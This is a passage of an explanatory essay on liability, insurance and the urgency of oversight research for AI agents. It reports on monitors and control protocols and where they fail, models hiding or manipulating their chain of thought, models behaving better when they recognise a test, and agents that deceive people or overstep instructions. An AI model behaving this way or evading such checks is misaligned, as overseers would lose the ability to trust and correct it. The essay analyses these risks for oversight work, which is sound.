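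Liability works poorly when the damage could exceed everything a company owns. Suppose a firm worth $100,000 uses an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $5 million of damage on each job. The average damage is $5,000 per job, but the firm can lose only $100,000, so its own expected loss is $100. A $100 review of each job that catches 80% of failures would save the firm only $80 on average, so the firm would skip it, even though it would save everyone else $3,920.

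Compulsory insurance could correct this, because the insurer would have to cover the full amount and could offer a lower premium to customers that use a reviewer. Similarly, cyber insurers have required many customers to adopt stronger login checks as a condition of cover. Some new insurers combine cover for AI agents with audits of how companies control those agents.

Many established insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover managers' decisions and professional mistakes.

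If an insurer excludes losses caused by AI, a company can still use AI agents but bears the risk itself, so it has more reason to check their work. Under a blanket exclusion, however, checking the work doesn't restore the cover. A large company can absorb the occasional loss, but a small law or accounting firm may not be able to, and clients often insist that such firms carry insurance. For these firms, a broad exclusion could rule out unsupervised agents almost as firmly as a law would.

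Insurers could lift this limit faster than anyone else discussed here, since many policies are renewed every year. They lack data on how often agents make expensive mistakes and whether one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. After a few years of moderate claims, insurers would probably offer cover again for an extra premium. If a single widely used model caused losses at thousands of companies in the same week, more policies would exclude such losses, and many firms would have to put people back in charge of work they had handed over to agents.

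## Deciding how urgent oversight research is

Putting people back in charge of agents' work helps only if those people can still tell good work from bad. Oversight research looks for ways to preserve that ability. Much of it concerns *scalable oversight*, methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, often with AI help. The usual argument for urgency is that if no limit on AI autonomy is near, these methods have to be ready before people can no longer check what agents do.

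### From a forecast to a deadline

That argument needs more than a forecast that agents will keep improving. It makes four assumptions:

- Capable autonomy keeps growing for several years, which is likely unless funding collapses or a strict law intervenes.
- People respond by checking less. Many programmers already do. The evidence from other professions is thin.
- At some point, people can't check work that could do serious damage.
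- Better methods take years to develop, and companies will use them once they exist.

The third assumption covers many different dates, because some work is harder to check than other work. A company can test software that nobody has time to read, but it may already struggle to judge a month-long research plan. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a study of legal responsibility for agents, cites research that found human oversight hardest to scale where work is easy to do and hard to verify. People will lose the ability to check agents on this kind of work first, but agents are also weakest at it for now, which gives researchers some extra time.

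The fourth assumption is the shakiest. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* reported no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable-oversight methods in production, and no literature on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments produced by automated research. Claude Code's auto mode is in production, but it does not judge whether a research result is correct. The lack of adoption could mean that the field badly needs money, or that its methods are too immature for money to help much yet.

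### A project that has to finish in time

A made-up example shows how the timing works. Suppose a research group is considering a project to develop a better way of checking agents' work, and that:

- the project takes three years, and more money would not shorten it;
- agents that need the result arrive in two years (60% likely), in five years (20%) or never (20%);
- nobody else will produce the same result.

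The table compares this project with a less ambitious one that takes a year. The last column shows how long, on average, people would have the agents but not the method.

| Project | Finishes | Chance of being in time | Average time without the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, started now | Year 3 | 20% | 0.6 years |
| Three years, started in three years | Year 6 | 0% | 2.6 years |
| One year, started now | Year 1 | 80% | None |
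| One year, started in three years | Year 4 | 20% | 1.2 years |

If the group starts the three-year project now, it will finish in time for agents that arrive in five years. If it waits three years, it will finish too late even for those. In the most likely case, agents arrive in two years and the project will be late either way, but starting now reduces the delay from four years to one.

How much that matters depends on the kind of damage. If unsupervised agents mostly cause losses that people can repair, running them for three fewer years is a large benefit. If they cause an irreversible disaster in the first year, a method that arrives a year late doesn't help, and only the 20% chance of having it in time matters.

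Fast progress also favours shorter projects. The one-year project is four times as likely to be in time, so if a late result is worth nothing, the three-year project's result has to be four times as valuable to make it the better choice. If progress were slower, with a 20% chance of agents arriving in two years and a 60% chance of them arriving in five, the one-year project would still have an 80% chance of being in time, and the three-year project would have a 60% chance. The longer project would then need to be only a third more valuable.

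A funder who expects fast progress should prefer work that produces something usable within about a year, such as measuring how often existing monitors miss serious mistakes. But if every funder did this, nobody would be ready for the problems that only long projects can solve. A research group can reduce the conflict between quick results and long projects by planning a long project so that each stage produces something companies can use.

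### What a limit would change

If capable autonomy stopped growing in 2027, the agents in the example might never be built, and oversight researchers would have more time to deal with existing agents.

Researchers would also understand agents better after a plateau, because they could test a method for years on the same kind of system. At METR's latest pace, the time horizon of the best agents grows tenfold during a one-year project and about a thousandfold during a three-year one, so a method designed for today's agents may not work on the ones in use when the project ends.

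One important oversight method is already becoming less useful as models improve. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out, to learn how they behave in situations unlike those in training. The company tries to reward only the result, because training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning could teach it to hide the rest. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool calls that developers have to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do much more without writing any. A plateau would probably stop the last two problems from getting worse, but the first might still grow as companies connected the same models to more tools.

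However, people could keep reducing supervision even if agents stopped improving. In some work, people still give agents less autonomy than the agents can handle, though the gap is closing, and companies can run more copies of the agents they have. If an average OpenAI researcher spends a quarter of the day on oversight, they already have less than three minutes for each hour an agent runs. If agent hours per researcher doubled every year for three years, that would fall to about 20 seconds, even with no improvement in the agents.

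Better understanding of an agent could even speed up the decline in oversight. A company that has used the same agent for three years knows where it usually fails and will feel safer leaving it unsupervised. That is reasonable for common mistakes, but a few years without serious incidents are weak evidence that rare, very harmful mistakes won't happen. The plateau in autonomy might also end. If it came from a shortage of chips or from training methods that had stopped working, a new algorithm could restart growth with little warning.

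The type of limit matters as much as its date. A chip shortage would restrict how capable agents become but leave companies free to cut review, while a law requiring a trained supervisor would preserve review without restricting capabilities. If capabilities stall, research on supervising systems far beyond human ability becomes less urgent, but research on where to direct scarce human attention remains almost as urgent.

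If lack of confidence in monitoring limits AI progress, as Pachocki expects, better oversight would remove that limit. Companies would have a commercial reason to fund oversight research, and any success would also let them train more capable models sooner.

### The case for waiting

The best argument against spending heavily now is that later models will make the research easier. Pachocki notes that practical advances in alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and monitoring have usually been closely tied to general AI progress. Nobody could have tested chain-of-thought monitoring properly before reasoning models existed. He also thinks researchers are unlikely to soon develop a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations without help from more powerful AI.

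Future agents may do much of the oversight research themselves. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects such a system could also do safety and alignment research. A three-year project started in December 2026 would finish 21 months after that date.

Waiting for better agents would not make a three-year research project finish earlier. If agents double the speed of research 18 months from now, a group that starts today will have done half the project by then and will finish the rest in nine months, for a total of two and a quarter years. A group that waits for the better agents will finish three years from today.

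Waiting makes more sense if the budget is fixed. If better AI agents will let a million dollars buy ten times as much research in 2028 as it does now, a funder might sensibly save some of it. But a field also needs people who know its problems, and they can't gain that experience all at once when the better agents arrive.

A more serious objection is that if agents do the oversight research, somebody has to check it. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, so giving them the job doesn't solve the problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds a similar circularity in Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly, which is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI.

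People can check some oversight research without trusting whoever did it. For example, they can plant known acts of sabotage in a thousand pieces of work and count how many a new monitor catches. Companies also have good commercial reasons to develop ways of checking agents' results, because they need to do so in many other fields. But tests with planted sabotage cover only the kinds that someone thought of, and an undetected flaw in a monitor can do far more harm than one in a marketing plan.

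Where people can easily score the results, it therefore makes sense to leave some research to later models. Research on how to check everything else should start now, because the later models' usefulness depends on it. Pachocki also wants companies to direct automated research towards alignment and monitoring, and to slow down where necessary, rather than simply wait.

### How well weaker overseers do

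Most scalable-oversight methods try to make judging an answer easier than finding it. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. In self-critique, a model lists the flaws in its own work for a person to check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested some simple versions of this idea on people who knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and found no overall advantage. In one of its two studies, doing online research made people more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones.

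Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, and his colleagues measured what happens as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. On this scale, a player rated 400 points higher wins ten times for every loss, so the weaker player has a 9% chance:

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*g* / 400))

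Here *g* is the gap between the two players' ratings in that particular game. It can be smaller than the gap in their general ability if the game favours the overseer. A player's rating in a game rises with general ability, but it is flat for systems too weak to play at all and for systems so strong that they have nothing left to learn.

The researchers also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. They estimated how often this would work across a general gap of 400 points in four games:

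| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for hidden traitors | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, in which the overseer looks for a hidden weakness in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The success rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger still.

Adding steps doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, which cancels a 400-point gap in general ability. One step then works half the time. Two steps of 200 points each work 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. Each of four steps is more likely to work, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. If the total gap doubles to 800 points, the best arrangement works only 33% of the time.

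The figures from Engels come from simplified games and models available by early 2025, so they don't predict how often a 2026 monitor will miss a real act of sabotage. The lasting result is that oversight gets harder as the capability gap between overseer and agent widens, unless the task favours the overseer. A low success rate can be enough when the overseer gets many chances. A monitor that has a 10% chance of catching each independent attempt has a 90% chance of catching at least one of 22. That helps against an agent that cheats regularly, but not against a single disastrous action.

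More recent work suggests that a capable monitor may also not know what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine AI monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. The monitors averaged 61% on the easiest version, where guessing would score 50%, but models scored nearly 100% once they were told what to compare. More capable monitors did no better in this small sample. If that holds more widely, waiting for smarter models will not be enough to produce good monitors.

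*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes another way to help a judge weaker than the systems it judges. Two AI consultants answer the same question and try to resolve their differences before the judge decides. Disagreement can expose mistakes, but the analysis assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which both consultants agree, so a mistake they both make is likely to be accepted.

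Researchers in a related field, AI control, design monitoring and restrictions that should hold even if an agent is actively trying to get around them. They have begun to apply these methods to working agents. They have also set out how a company could argue that such controls make a possibly misaligned model safe to use, but *Comprehension Audits* reports that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument of this kind.

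### Safety that depends on limited ability

If oversight is still this weak, why haven't AI agents caused a catastrophe? One answer comes from a review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The *Risk Report* argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, is low. Its first main claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to do harm undetected. Other claims concern how the models behave and how well safeguards would contain them.

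Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or training meant to make them behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

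The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. Still, their reasoning shows why the question of limits matters for safety. A company can argue that its model could not cause a catastrophe, would not try, or would not get past the safeguards. Growth in ability weakens the first argument even if nothing else goes wrong. If ability levelled off, that argument could hold for years.

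At the latest pace METR reported, the time horizon of the best agents would have grown about 2.5-fold between mid-July and early December. Planning long projects and recovering from mistakes help a model complete longer tasks and also do covert harm, though the time horizon does not measure how well it can do the latter. As growth continues, developers will have to rely more on models' good behaviour and on effective safeguards, the parts of the case that METR found less convincing.

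They may also find it harder to tell when the first argument has failed. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Anthropic says its own assessment could be wrong if models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, if abilities change suddenly with scale, or if models recognise more often that they are being tested. The last of these was already METR's main concern in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage (METR, 2026). If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real work.

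A second assessment suggests there may be little time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop development. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the company's revised safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

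In its June progress report, METR (2026) described agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions when tasks were hard, but knew of none that had sought long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This makes a planned takeover by current agents look unlikely, but it does not show that more capable agents would behave the same way.

### Banning full autonomy, or preparing for failures

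Some researchers would rather not depend on better oversight arriving in time. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues that risks to people grow with the control they give an agent, and that partly autonomous agents can provide many of the benefits with less risk. It defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code without constraints that people set in advance. As a warning, it describes a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

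*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) rules out systems that can develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. This definition would allow a coding agent that works alone for a week on an assigned task. Under the first definition, whether the agent was allowed would depend on what restrictions it had while it ran its code. Lawmakers would have to choose one definition for any ban, and regulators would need a way to enforce it.

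A ban would remove the most extreme cases, but oversight research would still be needed. A rule that keeps a person in charge protects people only if that person notices what is wrong, and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment usually didn't. An effective ban would make better oversight more valuable, because every permitted agent would need a competent supervisor.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, whatever the cause. A hospital with tested backups can keep treating patients after an attack on its computers, whether the attacker was a criminal or an agent that exceeded its instructions. Resilience also protects against people who deliberately run agents without oversight.

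Oversight and resilience each reduce damage by a proportion, so their effects multiply. If agents would cause $100 million of damage without any protection, oversight that prevents 90% of it leaves $10 million, and resilience that halves the rest leaves $5 million. Doubling the damage that gets past the overseers would cancel the benefit of resilience. A funder should compare what the next improvement in each would cost. If few people have worked on resilience, the first improvements there may be cheap.

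Resilience cannot replace oversight where recovery is impossible or where nobody notices the damage. If an agent gives a company a plausible but mistaken research plan, backups will not reveal the mistake. Work on resilience also has deadlines. Pachocki thinks people have only a short time to use the best available models to secure critical computer systems before other AI systems learn to break into nearly all of them.
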